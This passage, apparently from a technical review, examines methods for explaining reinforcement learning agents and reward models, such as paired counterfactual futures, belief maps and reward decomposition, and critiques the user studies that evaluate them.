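The confidence condition is weaker than its description. It uses an average, so one agent with a share of 1.0 can make up for another with 0.61. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. The merging task has five actions, and if their values had to lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible share would be e/(e + 4), or 0.40, so nothing would pass a threshold of 0.8. The program must therefore be using the original values. But then an agent whose best action leads the other four by 2 has a share of 0.65. If a designer doubles every reward, the lead becomes 4 and the share rises to 0.93, so the agent now counts as confident even though its policy hasn't changed.

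The rescaled values can cause a worse mistake. Suppose two highway agents trained on the same reward, which was mostly for speed. One overtakes well, and its action values range from 0 to 100. The other never learned to overtake without crashing, so it stays behind trucks, and its values range from 0 to 20. They reach a state where they disagree:

| | Skilled agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the branch state | 80 | 16 |
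| The same, rescaled | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value at the end of its own future | 90 | 18 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If each agent's best action has a value at least 4 higher than any of the other four, the pair passes all three conditions. The t-test would then find a difference in speed, and the program would report that the weak agent prefers to drive slowly, when it actually drives slowly because it can't overtake. Rescaling removed the evidence that could have shown this, because each agent's values now measure success only relative to the best that agent has managed.

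The weak agents in the merging experiment had a tenth of the training and no workable strategy, so the experiment didn't test an agent like the one behind the truck, which is competent within its limits.

Rescaling can also make the two value conditions almost meaningless. If a crash is worth −1,000 and all ordinary states are worth between 0 and 100, the ordinary states rescale to between 0.91 and 1. Two agents with such values will meet both conditions wherever no crash is near, even if their prospects are very different. Agents with real preferences can also fail the conditions. For example, a cautious agent might spend most of its time near the top of its range and a fast one near the middle of its range, even though both do their jobs well.

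If both training rewards are known, a better test is to score both futures with both rewards. Take the invented pair from the previous section, and suppose that Agent 1 produced the future with seven right-lane steps, while Agent 2 produced the one with four right-lane steps, two lane changes and three fast steps:

| | Agent 1's future | Agent 2's future |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with Agent 1's reward | 56 | 41 |
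| Scored with Agent 2's reward | 7 | 38 |

Each agent did better by its own standard, so this looks like a difference in preference. With the skilled and the weak agent, the overtaking future would score higher on both rows, which suggests a difference in skill. Every comparison stays within one row, so the totals don't need rescaling. For the comparison to be fair, the futures have to run long enough or end in similar enough states.

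The agents' own action values can't replace the rewards in this comparison. Each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its estimates always favor its own choice over the other agent's, even when those estimates are wrong.

### Pairs of futures with a reward attached

For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, so researchers train a neural network to act as one, using human judgements or demonstrations. The learned reward function is as hard to interpret as the policy. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Jan Wehner, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, uses pairs of futures to inspect the learned reward function.

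A Counterfactual Trajectory Explanation consists of two short trajectories that start in the same state and continue with different actions, and the average reward per step that the learned reward function gives each one. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves towards the next lane gets +2. The function might penalise swerving or being close to the other lane, and a reader would need another pair of trajectories to tell which.

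In their work on insulin doses, Dong and colleagues also pair futures with their rewards, but the reward is a written rule that anyone can look up, with penalties for blood glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. When the reward function is learned, the scores themselves need to be explained.

Wehner and colleagues judge each pair by six criteria:

| Criterion | What scores well |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward, in either direction |
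| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two trajectories |
| Diversity | A length, starting time or direction of difference that earlier pairs haven't shown |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | A higher average reward for the alternative than for the original |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The program rescales each criterion from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. The right weights depend on the reader, so Wehner and colleagues suggest trying many random sets of weights and keeping the one from which that reader learns the most.

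Together, validity and realisticness favour alternatives that score higher than the original. In the best set of weights found, validity had a weight of 0.98 and realisticness 0.30. Ignoring rescaling, an alternative that scores one point above the original gains 1.28 from these two criteria, while one that scores a point below gains 0.68. Readers will therefore tend to see cases where the reward function favours something the agent didn't do, but these cases don't show that the agent usually chooses badly.

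### Searching for good pairs

Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization adapts a search method familiar from programs that play board games. It treats every state on the original trajectory as a possible starting point and builds a tree of action sequences from there. One round of the search has four steps:

1. Pick a promising sequence that still has untried actions, balancing high scores so far against sequences the search has rarely visited.
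2. Add one of the untried actions.
3. Continue with random actions, with a 35 percent chance of stopping at each step, and score the resulting pair by the six criteria.
4. Use that score to update the estimates for every shorter sequence that led there.

After ten rounds, the program commits to the best next action and repeats the process until the trajectory ends. It ignores actions that the policy gives a probability of 0.003 or less. Finally, it keeps the best pair from all the starting points.

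Deviate and Continue is simpler. From each state on the original trajectory, it draws actions from the policy until one leads to a different state from the original. It does this three times in a row, then lets the policy continue, with a 55 percent chance of stopping at each step. It too keeps the best pair.

### The test in a burning building

Wehner and colleagues tested both generators in Emergency, a small grid world in which an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and fight a fire. The true reward was 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step at the fire extinguisher. They trained an expert agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its runs, and used a learning algorithm to infer a reward function and a matching policy from those runs. The generators were then used to explain the inferred reward function. A baseline chose starting states and actions at random.

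| | Monte Carlo | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step | 21.0 | 20.5 | 42.6 |

The study used a neural network in place of human readers. The network was trained on 800 explanations, encoded as 46 hand-picked features such as the number of people saved or the distance to the extinguisher, to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference between the two. It was tested on 600 new explanations from all three generators.

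Networks trained on the Monte Carlo explanations did best, those trained on Deviate and Continue did significantly worse, and those trained on random explanations did much worse again. But even after 800 examples, far more than a person would sit through, the best correlation between predicted and actual rewards was no higher than 0.60, which accounts for at most 36 percent of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low correlation, among them that the learned function was noisy and often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike.

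The ranking of the generators also depended on which model learned from the explanations. With a simple linear model instead of the network, Deviate and Continue did best, though all the correlations were poor, between 0.1 and 0.4. Validity mattered for both models, which makes sense because a model can learn little from a pair with nearly equal rewards. The evidence on state importance was mixed. Its weight correlated moderately with how much the network learned from the Monte Carlo explanations, yet it was 0.94 and 0.97 in the least informative sets of weights for that generator. The policy can strongly favor one action in a state where the reward changes little over the next three steps.

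The experiment measured whether readers could predict the learned reward, but not whether they could find mistakes in it, which is the reason for inspecting it. Since the true reward in Emergency is known, researchers could deliberately introduce an error and test whether readers find it. For instance, they could learn the reward from an expert that ignores the fire.

### What a reward score shows about the agent

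The scores in these explanations come from the reward function, not the agent. If the agent trained on that function, the scores are good evidence about its training reward. They don't establish what the agent prefers, because they would be the same even if the agent had learned nothing.

The Monte Carlo search picks the actions in its alternatives to produce a good explanation, even though the alternatives look like things the agent might do. Deviate and Continue does use the agent's policy, but about three of its five steps are deliberate departures from the original path.

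A few steps may not reveal what an agent prefers, even if it has learned perfectly, because it maximises reward over the long run. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for every square the agent moves closer to an exit, subtracts 1 for every square it moves away, and adds 10 for each person rescued. A run ends only at the exit, and there is no discounting. Every route from the same starting square to the exit earns the same total for movement, because each step back has to be made up later. Complete runs therefore differ only in their rescues, and the best policy is to go back for people. In a three-step explanation, however, walking towards the exit averages +1 per step and walking away averages −1, so a reader would naturally conclude that the agent wants to get out.

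A learned reward function assigns rewards even to states that the agent never reached in training. Those rewards had no direct influence on the agent's policy, so an error in them may be harmless for this agent but serious for the next one trained on the same function.

An inspector can apply the learned reward function to the futures the agent chooses and to the alternatives. If the agent keeps choosing the future with less reward, and longer rollouts don't make up the difference, it has probably failed to learn what the function rewards. If it chooses the future with more reward, it may have learned the reward, or it may have another aim that leads to the same futures.

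### Reward models for chatbots

Developers of chatbots train reward models too. Such a model gives a number to a response, and the chatbot trains to write responses that get high numbers. The usual training method turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If a language reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, the first has a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, point out that a single score has no clear meaning outside such a comparison, which makes contrast a natural way to explain these models.

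One method for inspecting a reward model takes two responses to the same prompt and has a language model rewrite them along fifteen attributes, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Each rewrite makes the preferred response worse or the other one better. In one example, a student asks for advice on school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score, but the reward model still prefers it. Making it encourage cheating reverses the preference. Over many prompts, the share of reversals for each attribute shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

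A fixed list of fifteen attributes can miss behaviours that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose specific behaviours that might explain a preference, then tests each proposal in two ways. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Proposals that pass both tests are used as good examples for further training.

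For the three reward models they examined, explanations from the best explainers passed both tests 48, 41 and 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training and 19 to 23 percent for Jiang and colleagues' method. As a rough baseline, if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the explanations would pass both. The training therefore helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail at least one test that their own wording implies they should pass.

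These methods compare edited responses, not rollouts. The language model that rewrites them may produce text the chatbot would never write, just as the Monte Carlo search may produce a route the agent would never take. This is fine for studying the reward model. To learn about the chatbot, an inspector could stop it partway through a response, force a different next word, let it finish, and score both versions. If the chatbot regularly writes the lower-scoring version when left alone, the reward model is a poor guide to what the chatbot learned.

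## Testing whether people draw the right conclusions

A person can watch several pairs of futures, feel sure of what the agent prefers, and be wrong. To find out how often this happens, researchers train agents on rewards they chose and ask people to work out what those rewards are. Such tests are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

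### The two COViz studies

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on their three highway agents. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and offered them $3 plus 30 cents for each agent whose preferences they identified correctly. For each agent, participants viewed four scenarios and then compared its three rewards in pairs, answering, for instance, whether the green car prioritized high speed or changing lanes. There were nine questions across the three agents, and participants could return to the explanations while they answered.

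In the first study, each participant saw only one type of explanation: plain video summaries of the agent's driving, paired futures, reward decomposition bars (which split the action value by kind of reward), or paired futures and bars together. In the second, each participant saw every type except the plain summaries, with a different one for each agent. Amitai and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, which left 115 of 147 participants in the first study and 49 of 50 in the second.

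| Explanation | Participants, study 1 | Share correct, study 1 | Share correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video summaries | 27 | 0.31 | not tested |
| Paired futures | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Paired futures and bars | 27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination beat each of its parts in both studies (p < 0.001), while the difference between paired futures and bars wasn't significant in either. The second study always presented the combination last, so practice may have improved participants' results with it. The first study didn't have this problem, and its result was nearly the same.

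The gain may come from the extra bars rather than from the videos, though. According to the caption of the paper's illustration, the bars-only condition showed bars for the chosen action, while the combined condition showed them for both the chosen and the alternative action. Participants in the combined condition could therefore tell from the bars alone which kind of reward the agent was giving up. Testing another group with both sets of bars and no video would show how much the video adds.

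The relevant comparison for whether an alternative future helps by itself is 0.42 against 0.31. Amitai and colleagues report a significant improvement over plain summaries (p = 0.002), but they appear to be referring to the combination rather than alternative futures alone.

The combination helped most with Agent 1. Amitai and colleagues call this agent tricky because its second preference, the right lane, tends to go together with its first, changing lanes. As the first section noted, that order contradicts their table of weights. The table is probably correct, because the earlier *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used the same weights, called this agent "The Good Citizen", and described it as getting its highest reward for the right lane. If the answer key had the same mix-up, it would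 have affected two of the nine questions, because Agents 1 and 3 have the same order of preferences except for the right lane and lane changes.

### What guessing would score

The chance level was probably one third, which would make the score of 0.42 for paired futures better than random, as Amitai and colleagues describe it. With only two possible answers, guessing would average 0.5. The paper doesn't list the answers, but a screenshot from the 2022 study shows a third option, "cares about both the same". Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, describe what appear to be the same experiments, and their participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent.

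However, guessing scores one third only if people pick all three answers equally often. None of the three COViz agents had equal weights for two rewards, so "the same" was never correct. If a guesser picks it with probability s and otherwise chooses at random between the two rewards, the expected score is:

(1 − s) / 2

A guesser who never picks "the same" therefore scores 0.5. Suppose people who saw plain summaries picked it 38 percent of the time and people who saw paired futures picked it 16 percent of the time. If everyone was guessing, the two groups would still score 0.31 and 0.42, which are the reported averages. The paired videos may only have made people more willing to commit to an answer.

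The answer key also wasn't balanced. Changing lanes was worth more than speed to two of the three agents and more than the right lane to two of the three, and the right lane was worth more than speed to two of the three. Someone could do well by giving the same order of preferences for every agent:

| Way of answering without looking | Expected share correct |
|---|---|
| Pick any of the three answers at random | 0.33 |
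| Pick one of the two rewards at random | 0.50 |
| Always rank lane changes first, right lane second, speed last | 0.67 |
| Always give the reverse order | 0.33 |

The third of these strategies scores higher than even the combination's 0.64. But that strategy is unlikely to explain the combination's score, because Amitai and colleagues found the same trend for each agent separately, and a person who always gave this order would get only one of three questions right for Agent 2. So there is fairly good evidence that the combination teaches people something, but the scores for paired futures alone could come from guessing.

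The 2022 study avoided part of this problem. Its fourth highway agent got a reward only for being in the right lane, so "the same" was the correct answer to the question about speed and lane changes.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

At the end of the second COViz study, the 49 participants ranked the three explanation types. Twenty-eight (57 percent) put the paired videos first, although these had the lowest score, and 26 (53 percent) put the combination last, although it had the highest. One of those 26 found the combination too confusing. Amitai and colleagues suspect that it gave people too much to attend to at once, and suggest revealing the information in stages.

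Ratings were no better a guide to accuracy than rankings. In the first study, satisfaction on a seven-point scale averaged 5.4 for plain summaries, 5.29 for the combination, 5.06 for the bars and 4.9 for paired futures. None of these differences was significant, but plain summaries had the highest average and the lowest accuracy. Confidence on a five-point scale averaged 4.04 among people who saw paired futures and 4.03 among people who saw the combination, even though the paired-futures group was wrong more than half the time.

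Septon and colleagues had found the same gap in 2022. They tested reward bars and two kinds of summary with 127 people on the highway and 159 people on Pacman. Bars significantly improved accuracy in both, but satisfaction and confidence didn't rise. On some questions accuracy was below one third, which suggests that the explanations misled participants or that many chose "the same". One highway agent earned 8 for speed and 5 for a lane change. Only 18 percent of people who saw videos of randomly chosen moments correctly said it preferred speed, compared with 55 percent of those who saw bars for moments picked by a ranking.

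Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars had an advantage in this test, because the question was about the quantities the bars display. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because participants with bars saw still images and the others saw videos.

People's preferences among explanations also vary between studies. The 82 participants in the pilot by van der Waa and colleagues favoured explanations with ample information, whereas about half of the COViz participants ranked the most informative explanation last. The pilot didn't include a test of whether participants understood the agent correctly, so its results can't show which explanations worked.

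Some recent research still relies on what participants report. *CausalXRL* (2026) presents explanations as small cause-and-effect diagrams. Participants gave them average ratings of 4.63 for helping them understand, 4.50 for being satisfying and 4.38 for being sufficient, which *CausalXRL* interprets as a sign that they found the explanations highly effective. Three ratings of trust averaged 4.38, 4.00 and 4.75. All six averages match multiples of one eighth rounded to two decimal places, so they may come from only eight people.

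*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a plan to test separately whether people prefer contrastive explanations and whether these explanations lead to appropriate trust, because people may prefer the less effective kind of explanation. Unlike a trained neural network, a BDI agent runs on beliefs, desires and intentions that a programmer has written down.

Satisfaction is separate from accuracy, but it still matters for a tool that people use by choice, because an inspector who finds the combined display exhausting may stop looking at it.

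### Picking the agent's goal from a list

Many user studies ask people to predict the agent's next action. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, participants see states from Atari games with a readable version of the policy and work out which action the agent would take. They also rate how much they trust agents in paired gameplay clips. Neither task shows whether participants know the agent's goal. Towers and colleagues argue that this is a serious omission, because a reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise its reward over a whole episode.

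Their alternative is goal identification. They trained four agents on the game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- 1 for every dot eaten
- 1 for every energy pill eaten, and 1 for every ghost eaten while it is blue
- 0.5 for every time step survived
- minus 0.5 for every time step survived, so that the agent tries to lose a life quickly

One hundred people saw explanations of these agents' decisions and picked each agent's goal from the list of four, so random guessing would average 25 percent. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. The participants then rated how well they had understood.

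| Method | What participants saw | Correct | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | A description and graph of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence about the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
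| SARFA | A heat map of what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

None of the four methods showed two futures branching from one state. The most successful one played a single future, so the result supports letting people watch what happens next, but it doesn't test whether an alternative future would add anything. That method also used a video, while the others used a graph, a sentence and a picture, so the type of display may account for some of the difference.

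How well people felt they understood was again a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the one-sentence description almost as highly as the video but were 24 points less accurate with it. Towers and colleagues found that most of these overall ratings did not correlate with accuracy across participants. Confidence in individual answers was a slightly better guide for the video, where 60 percent of "very confident" answers were correct, compared with 31 percent of "unconfident" ones. With the one-sentence description, only 21 percent of "very confident" answers were correct. With the heat map, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and 24 percent of those were correct, about what guessing would give.

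Breaking the scores down by goal reveals a flaw in the test that the average hides. Participants using the reward graph scored 50.5 percent for the agent that tries to lose a life, and averaged about 30 percent for the other three goals. Only the agent trying to lose a life had negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign without understanding anything else about the graph.

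A habit of choosing one answer can have a similar effect. With the one-sentence description, accuracy was 46.5 percent for the surviving agent and about 23 percent on average for the others. But people picked "survive" in 144 of 400 answers. If they had picked it that often regardless of what they read, they would have been right about the surviving agent 36 percent of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

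When people used the heat map to identify the goals of the four agents, their most common answer was wrong for every agent. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks may rely on different parts of the screen for the same goal. Viewers of paired futures could make a similar mistake if they assume that the most noticeable difference between the two videos determines the agent's preference.

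### Does the contrast itself help?

People often explain things by contrast, but contrast may not help them understand a policy. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with a maze. Participants read a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and predicted what an agent would do in a marked square. A complete tree named the action at every end point. In a contrastive tree, some end points were labelled only as the same action Alice would take. Participants had memorised Alice's rule: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

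Small trees had four or five end points, and large trees had nine or ten. Of 87 participants, 36 failed the practice questions twice, which left 51. They answered faster with the complete tree when the contrastive tree was large, regardless of the complete tree's size. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. When the contrastive tree was the smaller one, neither time nor perceived difficulty differed significantly. Contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure. Accuracy was high, between 72 and 92 percent, with no significant differences.

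Forgetting Alice's rule can't explain much of this, because 98 percent of participants recalled it correctly halfway through the contrastive questions. Narayanan and colleagues think keeping the rule in mind while reading the tree may have taken extra effort. With paired futures, viewers don't have to keep one side of the comparison in mind, because both are on the screen. But following two cars at once and remembering where they differed also takes effort.

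Contrast has helped with other tasks. Amitai and Amir found that people performed better with summaries of two agents' disagreements than with a separate summary of each agent, including when they had to choose between the agents. The paper on BDI agents cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Both tasks require a comparison, either between two agents or between what a driver did and what he could have done.

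There is some reason to expect paired futures to help people judge whether an agent prefers the right lane to speed, because that judgment is also a comparison. The COViz studies are the most direct evidence, but they are inconclusive because it is uncertain how well participants would score by guessing.

### A better test of paired futures

A better test would start with agents whose preferences the experimenters know and the participants don't. Three kinds of reward can be ranked in six orders. If the experimenters train the same number of agents for each order, half the agents will prefer each reward in any pair. Participants who have to choose one of the two rewards would then score 0.5 on average if they guessed at random or assumed the same order for every agent.

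Keeping "both the same" as a possible answer requires different agents. One set that works has six agents, each giving two rewards equal weight and the third either more or less weight. For every pair of rewards, two agents favour the first, two favour the second and two favour neither, so any way of answering without looking scores one third.

However, weights alone don't reliably determine the correct answers. As the first section showed for Agent 1, the same weights can produce a car that keeps right or one that weaves, depending on details of the reward rule. In Pacman, one of Septon and colleagues' agents earned 1 for a normal pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it focused on pills because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers therefore watched several full games and looked at the agents' action values before deciding what each agent preferred.

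The experimenter should decide in advance whether to ask participants about the training reward or about behaviour. For questions about behaviour, the answer key can come from the outcomes of many randomly drawn choices, using the counts and inequalities described earlier. Agents whose behaviour doesn't match their weights need separate treatment, since a participant may read the behaviour correctly and still get the training reward wrong. Each order also needs several competent, separately trained agents. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes pursued their goals badly, which could confuse anyone trying to identify those goals.

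Hiding the labels takes some care. A screenshot of the 2022 Pacman survey shows a video link whose file name contains "PP", the paper's abbreviation for the agent that prefers power pills. Few participants would have noticed, but a random file name would remove the clue.

The sign of the reward is harder to hide than a file name. Adding 1 to every step's reward would remove the minus sign in the Ms. Pacman test by turning -0.5 per step into +0.5, but the agent would then try to survive instead of trying to die. Instead, the experimenter can choose goals whose rewards all have the same sign, or show outcomes such as dots and ghosts without any reward numbers. Differences in scale are easy to remove, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

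To find out what the alternative future adds, the test needs several groups who see the same branch states:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only a description of the road and the possible rewards |
| 2 | The chosen future |
| 3 | The chosen and the alternative future |
| 4 | Reward bars for both actions |
| 5 | Both futures and both sets of bars |

If the third group does better than the second, the alternative future has helped. The difference between the fourth and fifth groups shows what the videos add to the bars, which the COViz studies couldn't isolate. The first group shows how people answer without evidence about the agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) included such a condition when it asked people to compare an agent before and after an update. Participants saw no demonstrations, demonstrations from the same situation, demonstrations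 from random situations, or demonstrations chosen to highlight the contrast between the two policies.

The experimenter could also show participants two unlabelled futures from a branch state they haven't seen before and ask which one the agent chose. This tests whether they have learned one of the agent's behavioural preferences, and it doesn't require an answer key based on rewards. The videos must not use colours that reveal the answer, as COViz's green and red cars would. The experimenter should also leave out pairs in which one car swerves and immediately swerves back, because that car is probably the one the experimenter forced.

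Another approach is to have people act on their conclusions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study with a robot arm that has learned an incomplete reward function. In one condition, participants watch the robot act on what it has learned before they demonstrate the task. In another, they first get an explanation of which feature of the task it hasn't learned properly. For each participant and condition, the researchers train a new reward function on the demonstrations and score it by how much true reward the robot's choices earn when it uses that function. In a highway version, people could correct the weights of an agent that drives badly.

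Accuracy and confidence need separate scores. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a share of correct answers, so participants should give the probability that their answer is right. The Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose two people each get 42 percent of the answers right. One claims to be 80 percent sure every time and scores 0.39, while the other claims 42 percent and scores 0.24. Their accuracy is the same, but the first is much more likely to act on a wrong conclusion. Satisfaction can go in a third column, as long as nobody uses it in place of the other two.

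The number of answers can make a study look more precise than it is. Thirty people who answer nine questions each give 270 answers. If the answers were independent and everyone were guessing with a one-third chance of being right, the standard error of the average would be 0.029, and a score of 0.42 would be three standard errors above chance. But some people are more careful than others, so one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.046, and 0.42 is less than two standard errors above chance.

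All participants in the COViz studies saw the same four scenarios for a given agent, so adding participants would have provided more evidence about those twelve scenarios but none about others. It would be better to give different participants different agents and branch states. Before the test, the experimenter can use a neural network as a stand-in reader to check cheaply whether a set of examples contains enough information to identify the preferences, though people may still fail to notice it. After the test, the experimenter should report the results for each agent and how often people chose each answer, because an overall average wouldn't show that a minus sign gave away the answer for one agent or that people tended to answer "survive".

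## What the agent expected and what the simulation shows

A blackjack player who holds 7 can safely take another card, because no single card can push the total past the limit of 21. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, examined two agents that held 7 while the dealer showed a 5. One was well trained, while the other had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands and tended to stop taking cards too early. The researchers simulated how each agent would play on, and during training they recorded the future states that entered each agent's action values. The second agent's record did not match its simulation, and going over 21 had more weight in its record than in the well-trained agent's.

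The second agent played safe because it had learned the wrong odds, not because its training reward gave a bonus for caution. Someone who saw only the simulated games might conclude that it likes to play safe. A simulator deals cards with the right odds, so even a perfect one would show what happens after an action, not what training led the agent to expect.

What the agent expected can differ from the simulation even when the agent isn't wrong. In cartpole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the physics involves no chance, so a simulation from the same start always runs the same way. But Yau and colleagues gave the agent only rounded positions and speeds. Many slightly different starts looked identical to it, so its record was spread over all the futures they led to.

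### Why action values aren't enough

It would be convenient to recover the expected future from the action values of a finished agent. Yau and colleagues argue that this is impossible in general, using a small example. An episode starts in state s₀, where "up" leads to s₁ and "down" leads to s₂, both without reward. The second move then ends the episode:

| First move | Second move | Total reward |
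|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

There is no discounting, so the value of s₀ is 2. That value is the same for "up, up" and "down, down", so it doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. They prove that whenever a task has several optimal policies, no interpretation produced after training can be guaranteed correct.

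The theorem depends on ties, because if only one policy is optimal and the action values are accurate, an inspector with a simulator can find the expected future by following the highest values. Exact ties are common in grids, where two routes often have the same length, but they should be rare on a highway where reward varies continuously with speed. Forcing the first action also removes the ambiguity in this example. After "up" the best move is "up", and after "down" it is "down", so the inspector can compare two definite futures. The ambiguity returns only if there are more ties later.

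Inaccurate values cause a similar problem even without a tie. Suppose a blackjack agent values a hit at −0.2, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. It may have learned to expect 40 percent wins and 60 percent losses, or 30 percent wins, 20 percent draws and 50 percent losses, since both average −0.2. Simulating the game wouldn't reveal which the agent had learned, because the simulator uses the true odds. This seems the more serious difficulty for inspecting a flawed agent, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

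### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues' solution is the belief map, H. For each state and action, it stores how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action from then on, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The program updates the map whenever it updates the action value:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γQ(s′,a\*) − Q(s,a) ]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*) − H(s,a) ]

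Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and a\* is the action with the highest value in s′. The term 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. The two rules are the same except that one adds up rewards and the other adds up visits.

Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives back the action value:

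Σ H(s,a)[x,b] · R(x,b) = Q(s,a), summed over all states x and actions b

The proof is by induction. At the start, every entry in both tables is zero, so the equation holds. Suppose it holds before some update. Multiplying the second rule by the rewards turns 1(s,a) into r and each H into the matching Q, which gives the first rule. The equation therefore holds after that update, and after every later one.

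In the small example, suppose α is 0.5, the agent goes up twice, and we update the last move first. Q(s₁,up) becomes 1. The map for that move has an entry of 0.5 for the move itself, and multiplying this by the reward of 2 also gives 1. Next, Q(s₀,up) becomes 0.5. Its map has 0.5 for the first move, which earns no reward, and 0.25 for the second, so the map gives the same value, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The map, like the action value, is still converging, so the entry of 0.25 isn't a realistic estimate of the chance that the agent makes the second move.

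"Belief" is a technical term here, because the map records which future states went into an action value, but the agent never uses it to choose an action. Yau and colleagues call the result an intended outcome, which claims more than the map shows. When a taxi agent drives to a passenger, its map includes every square on the way. Distinguishing the outcome the agent acts to bring about from the squares it merely passes through requires a definition of intent, which the map doesn't provide.

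An inspector can subtract one action's map from another's to see how the expected futures differ. In one state of the taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed different but equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the car stuck where it was.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires a reward that depends only on the state and action. In blackjack the same decision to stop can win or lose, so the researchers added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The maps also take a lot of memory. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 combinations, and storing a full map for each takes 9 million entries. For larger tasks, Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts, such as whether a chess piece is pinned, instead of complete states.

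The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. They start with random weights, so the action values and the belief map don't agree at the outset and the induction has no base case. Starting both networks with outputs of zero wouldn't restore the guarantee, because each update would change a network's outputs for many states at once, rather than one entry as in a table, and the two networks would change differently.

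For the taxi, the maps from deep networks looked similar to those from tables but were fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to misread an agent's intention and, in an extreme case, hold the wrong party accountable for an accident. Someone inspecting a deep agent can check how closely the map, multiplied by the rewards, reproduces the action values. A large difference means the map doesn't reliably explain those values, but a small difference is weaker evidence that it does, because a wrong map can still produce the right total.

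### Expected reward by time step

A belief map doesn't show when the agent expects to be in each state. If the taxi drives down a street to fetch a passenger and later returns the same way, the two trips overlap on the map. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) instead separate expected rewards by time step in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*.

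In their example, a drone can go down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the action values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Split by time step, they are:

| Steps of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 before discounting. The drone goes down only because the coins come sooner on that route, which a reader couldn't tell from the values 3.52 and 3.26 alone.

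The network learns these numbers using one output for each of the next N rewards and one for all later rewards. Training moves the first output towards the reward the agent received. It moves each of the others towards γ times the preceding output for the next state, because a reward six steps away now will be five steps away after the next move. The final output's target also includes that output's own discounted value for the next state. The outputs add up to the usual action value, which the agent uses to choose its actions.

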